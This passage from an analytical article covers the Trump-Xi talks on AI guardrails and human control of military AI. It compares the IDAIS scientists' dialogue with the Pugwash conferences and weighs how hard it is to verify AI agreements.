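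Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

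The most specific result came from Bessent the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. It is difficult to credit the scientists with this, because military AI is one of the subjects their documents avoid. The understanding looks more like an extension of the one on nuclear weapons. It is also weaker than it sounds, since the written statements released after the talks did not include it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Human involvement may also fall short of a human decision, for example if a general approves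 a list of targets in ten seconds because a computer produced it.

Both governments had announced a separate session of the dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether officials held it. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on given their relationship.

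### The comparison with Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences are the usual example of scientists influencing governments across a political divide. In 1955, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of the danger of nuclear weapons. About thirty scientists met two years later in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Noema credits the conferences with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

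That list is the same kind of claim as Zhang's. Nathan Gardels, who wrote it, co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice dialogue. He does not say what the scientists contributed to each treaty. Governments also had strong reasons of their own to negotiate, including the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout.

The scientists' influence on the test ban, however, is documented. A ban on underground tests was hard to verify because an explosion can look like a small earthquake. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could operate on each country's territory without foreign staff. In December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations. The two governments still could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow,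 so the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests, and the verification problem stayed unsolved for decades.

Pugwash is also a reason to be patient with IDAIS. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, the Non-Proliferation Treaty eleven years and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fifteen. IDAIS is three years old, so a similar wait would mean no treaty before 2029. But that may be too long to wait with AI. The London signatories expected dangerous cyberattack capabilities to spread within a year.

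An agreement between Kennedy and Khrushchev could stop nuclear tests because governments owned the weapons. The comparison with AI fails here because companies build most frontier systems, and some release models that anyone can copy. Trump and Xi would therefore still need domestic laws to make developers obey any treaty they signed. Gardels argues that only disinterested scientists can balance the companies' ambitions, but several IDAIS signatories run or work for AI companies. This makes the group less disinterested, but it also means the group includes people who would have to carry out an agreement.

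Verification is also harder for AI, because a nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect, while a dangerous model can sit on a company's servers with no outward sign. The scientists have asked for research on this since Venice, but they have not yet offered governments anything as simple as a sealed earthquake detector. Defining the AI incidents that Washington and Beijing must report to each other might be a more realistic start. It would need no new technology, and the two governments have already agreed to build the channel that would carry the reports.
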